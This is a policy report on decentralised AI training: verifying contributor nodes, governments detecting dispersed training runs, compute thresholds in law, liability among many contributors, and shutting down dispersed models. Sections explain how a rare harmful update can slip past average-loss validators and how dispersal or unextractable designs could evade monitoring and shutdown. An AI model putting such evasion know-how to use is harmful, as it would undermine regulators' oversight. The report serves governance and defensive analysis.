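SENTINEL places trusted verifiers between the pieces of a model. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that normally pass through it and flags values unusually far from that average. Corrupted activations can also make honest nodes further along look faulty, so when a verifier flags a node, later verifiers ignore the resulting alarms. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model on 176 machines, SENTINEL caught about 69% of the malicious nodes, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without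 an attack.

These results are good, but they depend on strong assumptions. The verifiers must be honest, all nodes must be honest during a warm-up period, and fewer than half the nodes holding any piece can be malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many malicious nodes a network can contain before the last condition is no longer safe to assume. If a network has 20 pieces with 50 copies of each and assigns nodes to pieces at random, the formula allows up to 224 malicious nodes out of 1,000, with 99% confidence. With 16 pieces and only eight copies of each, it gives no guarantee for even one malicious node.

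### Correct work and safe behaviour

All these methods test whether nodes followed a rule or made the model better at predicting text, not whether the model behaves well. A cryptographic proof can confirm that a model produced a given output, even if that output is instructions for making a weapon. Similarly, if a group agrees to train on harmful data and does the computation correctly, an honest recomputation will match its results and the training will pass the check.

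Proofs can still help with safety. An auditor who has tested a model can record a commitment to its parameters, and later proofs can show that the answers people receive come from the same parameters. This prevents a provider from passing the tests with one model and serving another, but it can't reveal a problem that the auditor's tests missed.

Another weakness of Gauntlet is that its main score is an average. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.02 on ordinary text but raises it by 5 on one passage in a million, where it trains the model to do something harmful. The average improvement falls from 0.02 to 0.019995, which no validator could distinguish from ordinary variation. The validator's small sample would almost certainly not include such a passage. Limiting the size of updates wouldn't help, because a harmful update need not be unusually large.

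SENTINEL has a similar gap. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the attacks it missed usually had little effect on the final loss, and they proved that undetected interference can move the result only a limited distance from where training would otherwise settle. This is reassuring for a group that wants to train a capable model, but much less so for an auditor worried about rare behaviour, because a model can have almost the same average loss and still respond dangerously to a few inputs.

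## How governments could detect dispersed training

A government can regulate a training run only if it knows the run exists. Frontier training runs have so far been easy to detect because they use such large data centres. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in two American state laws, would take about 29,000 H100 processors running at 40% of their top speed for 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power in total as its chips do, so the site would need about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 households use.

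### Why large data centres are easy to find

Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, and Epoch AI says the huge chillers needed to remove it are hard to hide. Its researchers compare satellite images with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate how much computing a site can do. In November 2026 they published a report on a Huawei data centre in China, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that the company SemiAnalysis sells similar estimates. Governments with legal powers and access to electricity meters can make better estimates than these outsiders.

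*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, however, that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Small training runs may not stand out at all. Training the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, for example, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Lawmakers chose to count compute because training data and algorithms leave no comparable physical trace.

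### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Compute threshold | Who has the main duties | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in total | Any provider of such a model, unless it shows that the model poses no systemic risk | The European Commission can amend it |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
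| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature, after yearly reports from 2028 |

The EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026. A model that passes the threshold is presumed to be among the most capable. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the same category if its capabilities are equivalent. A separate guideline figure of 10²³ FLOP helps identify general-purpose models, which carry lighter duties. Covenant-72B, trained by about 20 contributors at a time, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the guideline figure but only about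 a twentieth of the threshold for the most capable models.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that developers who pass the compute threshold but earn less than $500 million have lighter duties, including publishing a simpler report on each model and reporting critical safety incidents. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms that the compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners, and the state will publish a list of those who have filed.

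None of these thresholds depends on how many sites a run uses, so dividing a run among several sites leaves the developer's legal duties unchanged. But developers calculate their own compute totals, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check those figures or discover an undeclared run. The revenue tests do little to help, since they apply to companies that governments can already name. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), where it warned that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

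### What dispersal hides and what it doesn't

Suppose the developer in the opening example spreads the run over eight sites. By Epoch AI's earlier estimate, training on eight nodes takes 1.5 times as much compute for the same result, so the developer now needs about 44,000 chips. Power at each site falls from 40 megawatts to about 8, which makes the buildings smaller and less conspicuous, but buying the extra chips leaves stronger commercial signs.

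Chip purchases leave records with manufacturers, dealers and banks. Epoch AI uses company disclosures, analysts' figures and capital spending to estimate who owns Nvidia's chips (*Methodology*, 2026). A tax authority could go further and examine the accounts of a company whose electricity bills don't match its declared business.

More sites also require more people. If each of 20 technicians has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one does is 18%. With 200 technicians, it is 87%. The real chance may be lower, because someone who replaces a faulty fan may not know what the machine is computing.

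Network traffic is harder to judge. Kryś and colleagues suggest checking how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which addresses, but they expect that developers could disguise the pattern. INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, though infrequent exchanges can still be large. At the message size calculated earlier, each Covenant-72B contributor downloaded over 2 terabytes a day. All the updates passed through one commercial storage service, whose logs could have identified every participant's connection.

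Covenant-72B was trained openly, and the training could hardly have been kept secret because anyone, including a regulator, could join the network. A developer who wants secrecy has to limit participation to trusted people, so a small group must pay for all the hardware. Secret training by thousands of unconnected volunteers is therefore the least plausible case. Secret training by a single well-funded organisation with many small sites is more plausible, but it would leave a trail of purchases.

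### The dispute over compute governance

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, make a similar case in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough hardware to train a frontier model, even when all of a company's sites are counted together. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of compute. Sites built in secret would still be too big to hide, and connecting them would require laying fibre-optic cables, which would be conspicuous.

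Epoch AI's figures support the main point, since ownership has become more concentrated as companies have spread training over more sites. The argument about cables is weaker, because Kryś and colleagues report that the United States already has vast amounts of unused fibre, and Google's 12-billion-parameter training run across four regions needed only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Transformer* also notes that a shift towards reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, could make large sites and new cables unnecessary.

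The short list of owners is also more useful for finding frontier training than for finding all training above the legal thresholds. If the five largest companies hold 71% of the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, everyone else holds the equivalent of about 4.5 million, and the 29,000 chips in the example are less than 1% of that. As chips improve, more organisations will be able to pass a fixed threshold while remaining far behind the leading companies.

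Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (autumn 2024) that a fixed compute threshold covers more and more small developers as computing gets cheaper. But raising the threshold lets capable models fall below it, because developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Models that spend longer reasoning about each question further weaken the link between training compute and ability.

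Proposed rules would require data centres to check the identity of customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. Ball points out that evaders would then know how much they could rent from each data centre without a check. When Ball wrote, it was unclear whether developers could split training among data centres with different owners. Developers have since done so at a modest scale, with INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

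Ball accepts that thresholds work for identifying the few largest companies, and isn't much worried that those companies would hide their training. Heim and Pilz's case also depends on there being few companies to watch. The disagreement is over other developers, and over how long the threshold stays meaningful. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold partly addresses the complaint about efficient small models, but it doesn't help the Commission find undeclared models.

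Kryś and colleagues expect training to become harder to detect, but stress that low-communication methods change where developers can use chips without changing how many they need. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralised projects invent, and fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. They therefore expect export controls to remain relevant, and suggest extending them to memory speed and to the equipment that links chips within a node. This view seems the best supported for now, because decentralised runs remain far below the frontier. However, Epoch AI warns that many monitoring proposals depend on that gap.

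Milton Mueller rejects the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports his argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. The same chips can run a physics simulation or train a language model, which supports his claim that complete control is unrealistic. But regulators could achieve a good deal without complete control by tracking the most advanced chips, which fewer than two dozen factories could make in 2023. Mueller's position would be much stronger if ordinary home computers could train frontier models, but so far they can't. Even Covenant-72B's contributors needed data-centre processors.

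In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concludes from simulations that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while avoiding monitoring, at an unappealing but not prohibitive cost. Rahman proposes keeping the thresholds and adding countermeasures.

### Countermeasures

The ratings of readiness below come mainly from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which assessed 20 mechanisms in April 2026.

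| Measure | What it could detect | Main cost | What it intrudes on | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and pooled cloud records | One run split among several accounts | Low, as providers keep most of the records already | Customers' privacy and trade secrets | The records do; pooling is only partly in place |
| Chip registry | Missing chips, or many chips with one owner | Tracing chips already sold | Commercial secrets | Only trade statistics so far |
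| Location checks | Chips moved to a forbidden place | Under $1 million over several years | Secrecy of sites | Not yet, but software could do it soon |
| Registration by compute and memory | Undeclared clusters, once someone finds the chips | Monitoring many small clusters | Small companies and universities | Proposal only |
| On-chip meters | Total computation, wherever the chip is | Years of development | Owners' control and national sovereignty | No working prototype |
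| Inspections | Undeclared chips and links to other sites | Skilled staff | Premises and trade secrets | Methods exist; no AI treaty provides for them |
| Whistleblower protection | Projects that employees know about | Little | Employers' confidentiality | Partly, in California |

Cloud records are the easiest place to start. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, report that providers already track details such as the hardware each customer rents, for how long, and how much data goes in and out, but don't collect customers' code or training data. Suppose three providers each rent out 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the same developer. Each total is below 10²⁶, but the sum is 1.2 × 10²⁶, and only someone who receives all three records can add them up. Seferis and Fist propose reporting large jobs to a central body under coded customer names. They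 aim to stretch a hidden run to three years or more, by which time the resulting model would be out of date, but they don't claim that this would stop every evader.

The proposal relies on fewer than ten providers being able to host frontier training, and on those providers' governments cooperating. It can't cover developers who own their chips. In the United States, a 2023 executive order called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these checks in 2024 but had not put it into effect when the next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

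Software can also help identify what a rented machine is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and memory use. When training is rare, however, most alarms from such a classifier would be false. If 100 of 100,000 jobs are large training runs and the classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly, it flags 95 large training runs and 4,995 other jobs. Fewer than 2% of the flagged jobs are large training runs, so a flag is useful for choosing what to investigate but is not proof. Developers can also disguise their workloads, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes newer work on classifiers for disguised training.

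A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity and record its owner from factory to disposal. It works best for new chips, because few factories make them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that governments locate as many already-sold chips as possible at the start of an international agreement. Critics fear that an oppressive government could use a registry to decide who may compute.

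Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip's distance d satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

If a server sends a message to a chip through optical fibre and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Several dozen servers around the world could therefore narrow down where a chip is. This would help to find smuggled chips, but it would not show what they were computing or which other chips they were working with.

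MIRI's draft agreement originally required registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman found that an evader could avoid registration by networking smaller nodes, so MIRI added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Memory matters because a machine has to store the part of the model it trains, however slow its processors are. In Rahman's simulations, with the extra limit an evader needs five times as many nodes and spends nearly twice as much. The eight B200 processors expected of each Covenant-72B contributor would have exceeded both limits.

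But the rule would cover many harmless users. Ball notes that most universities have at most a few hundred graphics processors, and many of those clusters would exceed 16 H100s. Some large dispersed runs will also be legitimate. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) presents distributed training as a way for Europe to build frontier models despite limited power at any single site. Monitoring therefore has to separate declared runs from undeclared ones, and not treat dispersal itself as suspicious.

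Dispersal would affect on-chip meters less than any other measure, because each chip would count its own operations. One design puts 10,000 small security circuits on a chip. Together they use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design encloses the AI chip and a separate guard processor in a sealed case. The H100 already has counters, but its owner can access them through the chip's basic software, so they offer little protection against a determined cheat. Someone would also have to work out which chips' counts came from the same training run.

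*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and late 2034. The meters need not be impossible to break, because although a state could open up and alter a few chips in a laboratory, doing so to thousands would be impractical and would leave evidence for inspectors. The harder objection is political, because countries that import chips may not accept hardware that reports to someone else.

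Inspectors can visit data centres without new technology, and nuclear inspections offer a model. They can't regularly visit thousands of small sites, but finding one may lead them to others, since a node in a training run has to communicate with the rest. MIRI's *Summary* describes a related proposal to tap every cable into a facility and store coded fingerprints of the traffic. Auditors could later ask the owner to send the same data again and check that the fingerprints match, without reading the data.

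MIRI considers whistleblower protection easy to introduce because it requires no technical research. California's version protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but legislators removed contractors from its scope, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. This exclusion matters in a dispersed operation because the contractors who install and repair machines may be the only outsiders who know where the machines are.

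### Learning in other materials

These measures apply to digital chips and to the power, cloud services and factories that support them, so none would detect a material that learns. The 32-edge transistor network at the University of Pennsylvania uses about 3 watts while learning, and a tube of DNA needs no electricity for its reactions. Neither performs the integer or floating-point operations counted under the American laws.

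This gap isn't urgent, because these systems have so far learned only very simple tasks. An analogue system with as many parameters as a frontier model would probably need thousands of chips from specialised factories, where governments could track them much as they could track digital ones.

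## Who is responsible when many parties supply the parts

An authority that discovers a dispersed AI system still has to decide whom to hold responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the underlying difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it may be impossible to say who is to blame for the result. Blaming only the person at the top ignores how little they may have known or done, and blaming everyone equally understates the responsibility of those who did the most. Thompson therefore wanted to judge each official by what they contributed and could have known.

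The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software reused code from an earlier model with one of the same faults, but hardware safety locks on that model had stopped the fault from hurting anyone.

In such cases, it is easy to confuse who caused the harm, who could have prevented it, and whom a court or regulator can hold responsible, but these may be different parties.

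### Two safe modules in a dangerous combination

Suppose a hospital connects two modules from different makers. Module A reads patients' records and fills in a form, including a field for drug allergies. If the record is hard to read, A leaves this field blank. Module B uses the form to choose a drug, and it treats a blank allergy field as "no allergies".

A passed its maker's tests, in which a nurse read every form and followed up on any blanks. B passed its tests because every form in them was complete. If A leaves the field blank for 2% of 10,000 patients, and a tenth of those patients are allergic to the drug that B chooses, the combined system gives 20 patients a drug that could kill them.

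An investigator might look for the cause by replacing one module at a time with a safer one. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, each module is fully to blame here, because replacing either one prevents the harm. But suppose that, for another patient, A misses a clearly written allergy and B has a separate fault that makes it ignore allergies to that drug. Replacing only one module would not prevent the harm, because the other would still cause it, so by this test neither is to blame.

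| Modules in use | Blank field | Two separate faults |
|---|---|---|
| Both originals | Harm | Harm |
| Only A replaced | No harm | Harm |
| Only B replaced | No harm | Harm |
| Both replaced | No harm | No harm |

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the blame by averaging each part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. The investigator starts with two safe replacements and puts the originals back one at a time. The harm appears when the second original goes in if the cause is the blank field, and when the first goes in if there are two separate faults. Each module goes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets half the blame in both cases. The shares always add up to 100%, but they measure only effects, so they would be the same if A's maker had explained the blank fields clearly and B's maker had ignored the explanation.

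The hospital could have prevented the harm most easily, by testing the two modules together on some incomplete forms. It built neither module, but it was the only party that knew they would be connected. It may also be the only party patients can sue, if the makers are bankrupt or abroad.

California's frontier AI law doesn't settle who is responsible in this kind of case. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers only very large harms, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The law's definitions don't cover "materially contribute", and each maker in the hospital example could claim the exclusion by arguing that the other's module caused the harm.

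The but-for test works even worse for a single model with many contributors. If a model's layers sit on different machines, removing any layer stops the model, so every host would count as a cause of everything the model does. Leaving out one of the roughly 90,000 updates to Covenant-72B would probably change the model very little, so no single update would count as a cause of anything. Measuring each contributor's effect properly would mean repeating the training without that contributor, and doing this for all 70 or more participants would take about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the EU's threshold for the most capable models.

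### Who counts as the provider or developer

The EU AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover models built by a consortium. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the provider is then usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. A website does not become a model's provider just by hosting it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines aren't binding but show how the Commission will enforce the Act.

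For Covenant-72B, the obvious candidate is therefore Covenant AI, the company that organised the run, not the people who supplied processors. If a network had no coordinator and no contracts, the candidate under the guidelines would be the consortium, which might have no address, bank account or list of members.

California's law applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. If 20 unrelated contributors supply equal shares of a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, each supplies 6 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. An organiser who started the run would probably count as its developer, but could argue that the contributors, not the organiser, used the computing power.

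The revenue test creates a wider gap. The law adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning parties that control one another or have a common owner. Independent contributors are not affiliates, so a small organiser backed by 20 wealthy companies could fall below the $500 million threshold for the main duties. New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue test and probably a similar gap.

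Both approaches assume that someone identifiable is in charge. Kryś and colleagues warn that in a true peer-to-peer network, there might be no obvious party to hold accountable. Courts have already dealt with groups that claimed to have no one in charge, though not in cases about AI.

### Court rulings on decentralised organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) makes decisions by a vote of the people who hold its tokens, digital assets recorded on a blockchain. In 2021 the company bZeroX transferred its trading software to a group later called Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform and alleged that bZeroX's founders had made the transfer to escape regulation.

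The DAO lost by default in June 2023 because nobody appeared in court for it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) treats it as an unincorporated association, which counts as a "person" that can violate the Commodity Exchange Act. The token-holders controlled the software because they voted on the use of the keys that could update its code or suspend trading. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the removal of the DAO's website.

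Although the DAO's membership was international, the court found that it had enough connection with the United States to be sued there, because it offered its service in the country, some token-holders voted from there and the founders promoted it there. Anonymity did not prevent the lawsuit either. Matsumura and Hopkins explain in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* that the court accepted posts in the DAO's discussion forums as proper notice.

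Anonymity matters more when the regulator tries to collect the money. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO default judgment* notes that the regulator must establish who the members are before it can seize their assets. The founders were easier to reach. The CFTC (2023) states that a separate administrative order had found them liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations.

The ruling is a weak precedent because no one defended the case, so the judge had to assume that the CFTC's factual allegations were true. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes the lawyer Jason Civalleri, who explained that defending the DAO would have identified someone as a member and perhaps made that person liable for what the DAO did.

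*Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* (Goldman, 2024) describes a lawsuit against Lido DAO, which runs a service on the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels, an investor, sued after losing money on Lido's tokens. A company that appeared on Lido's behalf argued that Lido was only software. The court replied that Lido's alleged actions were those "of an entity run by people". In November 2024 it let the case continue on the theory that Lido was a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. Under California law, people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they never intended to.

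Three investment firms remained in the case as alleged partners because, according to the complaint, they had taken an active part in running Lido or planned to. Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) records that the partnership claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, failed. Goldman notes that it is unclear which token holders count as partners, since every Lido token carries a vote. None of the firms wanted to speak for Lido. A proposal to Lido's members, posted on Goverland, warned that the firms might try to escape liability and leave Lido as a defendant.

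An earlier California case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, is closer to a claim about a harmful AI model because it alleged negligence. A phishing attack had cost users of bZeroX's software $1.7 million. Matsumura and Hopkins report that the court found it plausible that every token-holder was a partner. Proskauer's *DAO deemed general partnership in negligence suit over crypto hack* adds that the partners could be jointly and severally liable, meaning a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them.

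In Sarcuni and Lido, the courts decided only that the claims could proceed, and the Lido case was still in court in September 2025. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) describes a contrasting appeal ruling, in which the court found that the operator of a decentralised exchange, who only wrote the code that others traded with, was not plausibly a seller of the tokens under securities law.

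These rulings probably apply best to AI projects whose contributors own and govern the model. Long proposes to pay contributors with shares in the model and let them govern it together, which comes close to California's description of a partnership. A Petals volunteer, who hosts a few layers without pay and has no vote, looks much less like a co-owner. The people who trained Covenant-72B are harder to classify because they were paid, but being paid for work does not by itself make someone a partner.

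A claim over an AI model would also be harder to prove. The CFTC only had to show that the DAO ran an unregistered platform, while someone harmed by a model would have to show what went wrong and that it caused the injury.

### The dispute between Covenant AI and Bittensor

Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. Bittensor consists of many projects called subnets, and Covenant AI ran three. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor.

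The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's allegation that co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled Bittensor, despite its claim to have no single controller. Three people managed the shared keys that approve network upgrades, and Dare said Steeves effectively controlled this group. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports Steeves's reply the next day.

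| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply | What both accounts support |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments to Covenant's subnets | Had no power to; sold some of their tokens, which affects payments whoever sells | Steeves sold tokens |
| Steeves took away the team's power to moderate its channels | Stopped Dare deleting critical posts, then restored the ability | A temporary restriction |
| Steeves withdrew the subnets' infrastructure | Did not know what this meant | Nothing |
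| Steeves sold tokens to put pressure on the company | Sold less than 1% of the amount invested in Dare's teams | The sales, but not the motive |
| Steeves controls the group that approves upgrades | No reply | Nothing about who directs the group |

TAO's price fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. The drop shows that investors cared about the dispute, but it isn't evidence of who was right.

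TAO Daily's *Bittensor community presses Const on the conviction upgrade* (Const is Steeves's nickname) reports that nobody could change the key that marks a subnet's owner, so Covenant AI could keep collecting 18% of the payments after it left. Steeves later proposed a vote on who should own Covenant AI's three subnets. People would vote by locking up tokens that unlock gradually, and their influence would be the amount still locked multiplied by the time since they locked it. Someone who locked 100 tokens for 100 days would score 90 × 10 = 900 after ten days and peak at 50 × 50 = 2,500 after 50 days. This would prevent anyone from buying tokens and taking over a subnet the same day, but ownership would still go to people with money.

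TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes a further plan to move governance from the Opentensor Foundation to the network and then dissolve the foundation. The plan makes sense only if the foundation still had considerable control. This supports a weaker form of Dare's claim, that Bittensor was less decentralised than it appeared, but doesn't show that Steeves could act alone.

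The dispute leaves little doubt that Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, so it would be the obvious party to ask first if the model caused harm. It would be much harder to decide whether Bittensor, which paid for the work, shared responsibility, and who would answer for Bittensor.

### The argument that dispersal improves accountability

Long argues that dispersal can make AI more accountable, partly because public data and methods would help users discover that a model behaves dangerously in rare situations. Many participants would also have to agree to a harmful change, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can alter it alone. Long also expects companies to race less, because contributors could train a larger model together than any could separately. Small countries could contribute computers and gain a say in the design.

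The Bittensor dispute supports part of this argument. Steeves's token sales were visible to everyone, and a similar dispute inside a private company might have left no public trail. But the records did not settle who was in control, because a public ledger can show which keys approved an upgrade but not whether one person told the other keyholders to approve it.

Long goes too far in claiming that openness would remove all risk of hidden faults. Public data shows what contributors were supposed to train on, but a harmful update can still pass the checks, as the weaknesses of Gauntlet show. Openness may also conflict with another advantage of decentralisation. Kryś and colleagues suggest that decentralised training could use private conversations, vehicle data and camera recordings without moving them from their owners' machines, which would protect privacy but prevent outsiders from inspecting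 the data.

Shared decisions can also create the problem of many hands. Suppose 1,000 token-holders, with one vote each, approve a harmful change by 600 to 400. No voter could have changed the result alone, so none of the 600 counts as a cause of the harm under the but-for test. A public record would still identify the accounts that voted for the change, which is more than most companies reveal about their decisions.

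### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Designated responsible party | Someone to receive questions, orders and claims | May have too little money to pay |
| Joint liability | Compensation even if most contributors are missing | Some people pay for what others did |
| Signed records of contributions | Proof of which key sent which update | A key may not identify a person |
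| Duties on infrastructure providers | Companies that a court can reach | They may not know what they are hosting |

Designating one responsible party is the simplest remedy, because victims and regulators then know whom to contact before anyone has worked out the cause. The EU guidelines come close to this by treating a consortium's coordinator as the provider. Matsumura and Hopkins recommend that DAOs set up a "legal wrapper", such as a company that can sign contracts and protect members from personal liability. They also recommend insurance, which their own law firm has developed for DAOs. Without insurance or other assets, a wrapper would protect members but have no money to compensate victims.

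Joint liability gives victims a better chance of payment. Suppose a court awards $10 million against 20 equal contributors but can identify only four. If each pays only a proportional share, the victims get $2 million. If all are jointly liable, the four owe the full $10 million, or $2.5 million each, five times their proportional share. Goldman warns that this liability would discourage people from buying tokens. It might also drive away careful, identifiable contributors, while those who are anonymous or have no money would have less to fear.

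If each contributor digitally signed every update, an investigator could prove which key had sent it. Storing Covenant-72B's 90,000 updates, at about 2 gigabytes each, would take roughly 180 terabytes, which is manageable for a project of that size. But the signatures would not show which update had caused the harm. Records are more useful when separate modules exchange readable text. In the hospital example, a log would show the blank field and what B did with it.

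Infrastructure providers are often the easiest companies to find. The CFTC notes that the Ooki order also applied to any company providing web hosting or domain names for the DAO's site. A law could reasonably require a storage service like the one that carried Covenant-72B's updates to keep account records and obey court orders. But the service could hardly judge whether a file of compressed numbers was dangerous.

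These remedies would probably work best together. A law could make contributors jointly liable unless their network named a responsible party, insured it adequately and kept signed records. California's partnership rules already create a similar incentive. Goldman points out that Lido could have protected its investors by forming a proper legal entity. If a network named nobody and its contributors stayed anonymous, courts would have to rely mainly on the companies that supply its storage, connections and computers.

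## Shutting down a dispersed system

An authority that wants to shut down an AI system has to decide whether to stop its training, stop it from running, or also prevent it from being restarted. If training stops, the parameters no longer change, but people can go on using the model. If the model stops running, nobody gets answers from it, but anyone who has saved the parameters can start it again. To prevent a restart, the authority has to destroy every saved copy of the parameters.

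No order could now recall the model Covenant-72B. Its training would have ended within minutes if all the contributors had switched off their machines, but Lidin and colleagues published the final parameters and some intermediate versions under a licence that lets anyone use them. At two bytes per parameter, the finished model takes up 144 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

A saved file does nothing without processors, however. Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open model at scale takes specialised hardware, typically housed in large clusters where a government can intervene. They are more worried about a network that could run models for the public without such clusters. MIRI uses "off switch" to mean all the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would make a shutdown possible, and treats building them as a separate decision from using them.

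### Why pieces and copies behave in opposite ways

Suppose 100 nodes run a model, and a shutdown removes each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If every node holds a whole copy, the model disappears only when all 100 nodes do. The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99997

Now suppose the operators cut the model into 20 pieces and keep five copies of each. The model needs at least one copy of every piece. A given piece survives with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, so all 20 survive with probability

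(1 − 0.9⁵)²⁰ ≈ 0.00000002

or about 2 in 100 million. On average, ten nodes remain in both cases. Ten whole copies are ten working models, but ten nodes with one piece each hold at most half of a model that has 20 pieces.

The divided model withstands ordinary breakdowns much better. If each node fails with probability 0.1, the model survives 99.98% of the time. If that probability rises to 0.5, it still survives 53% of the time.

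The assumption of independence matters a great deal because one company may own many of the nodes and obey or refuse an order for all of them at once. In the table, the probability of removal stays at 0.9, but the number of owners making the decision varies. In the middle row, five owners each hold the first ten pieces, and five others each hold the rest.

| Who decides | Chance that a whole copy survives | Chance that the divided model survives |
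|---|---|---|
| 100 owners with one node each | 0.99997 | 0.00000002 |
| Ten owners with ten nodes each | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| One owner with all 100 nodes | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When one owner controls many of the machines, copies of a model are easier to eliminate, but a model divided among the machines is harder to eliminate, because an owner who refuses to shut down keeps many different pieces running. Shared power supplies, cloud companies and software faults have a similar effect. The figure of 2 in 100 million is therefore far too low for most real networks.

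An authority that knows which five nodes hold the same piece can stop the divided model by removing only those five, instead of removing nodes at random. The unextractable design by Long and colleagues would make this difficult, because it assigns nodes to pieces at random and doesn't reveal which piece each node holds.

An unextractable model could be hard to shut down from outside, but the same design may also make it harder to restart once every copy of a piece is gone. In an ordinary divided model, someone can replace a lost piece from an old backup. The pieces of an unextractable model keep changing together, so an old backup of one piece would not fit its neighbours without further training.

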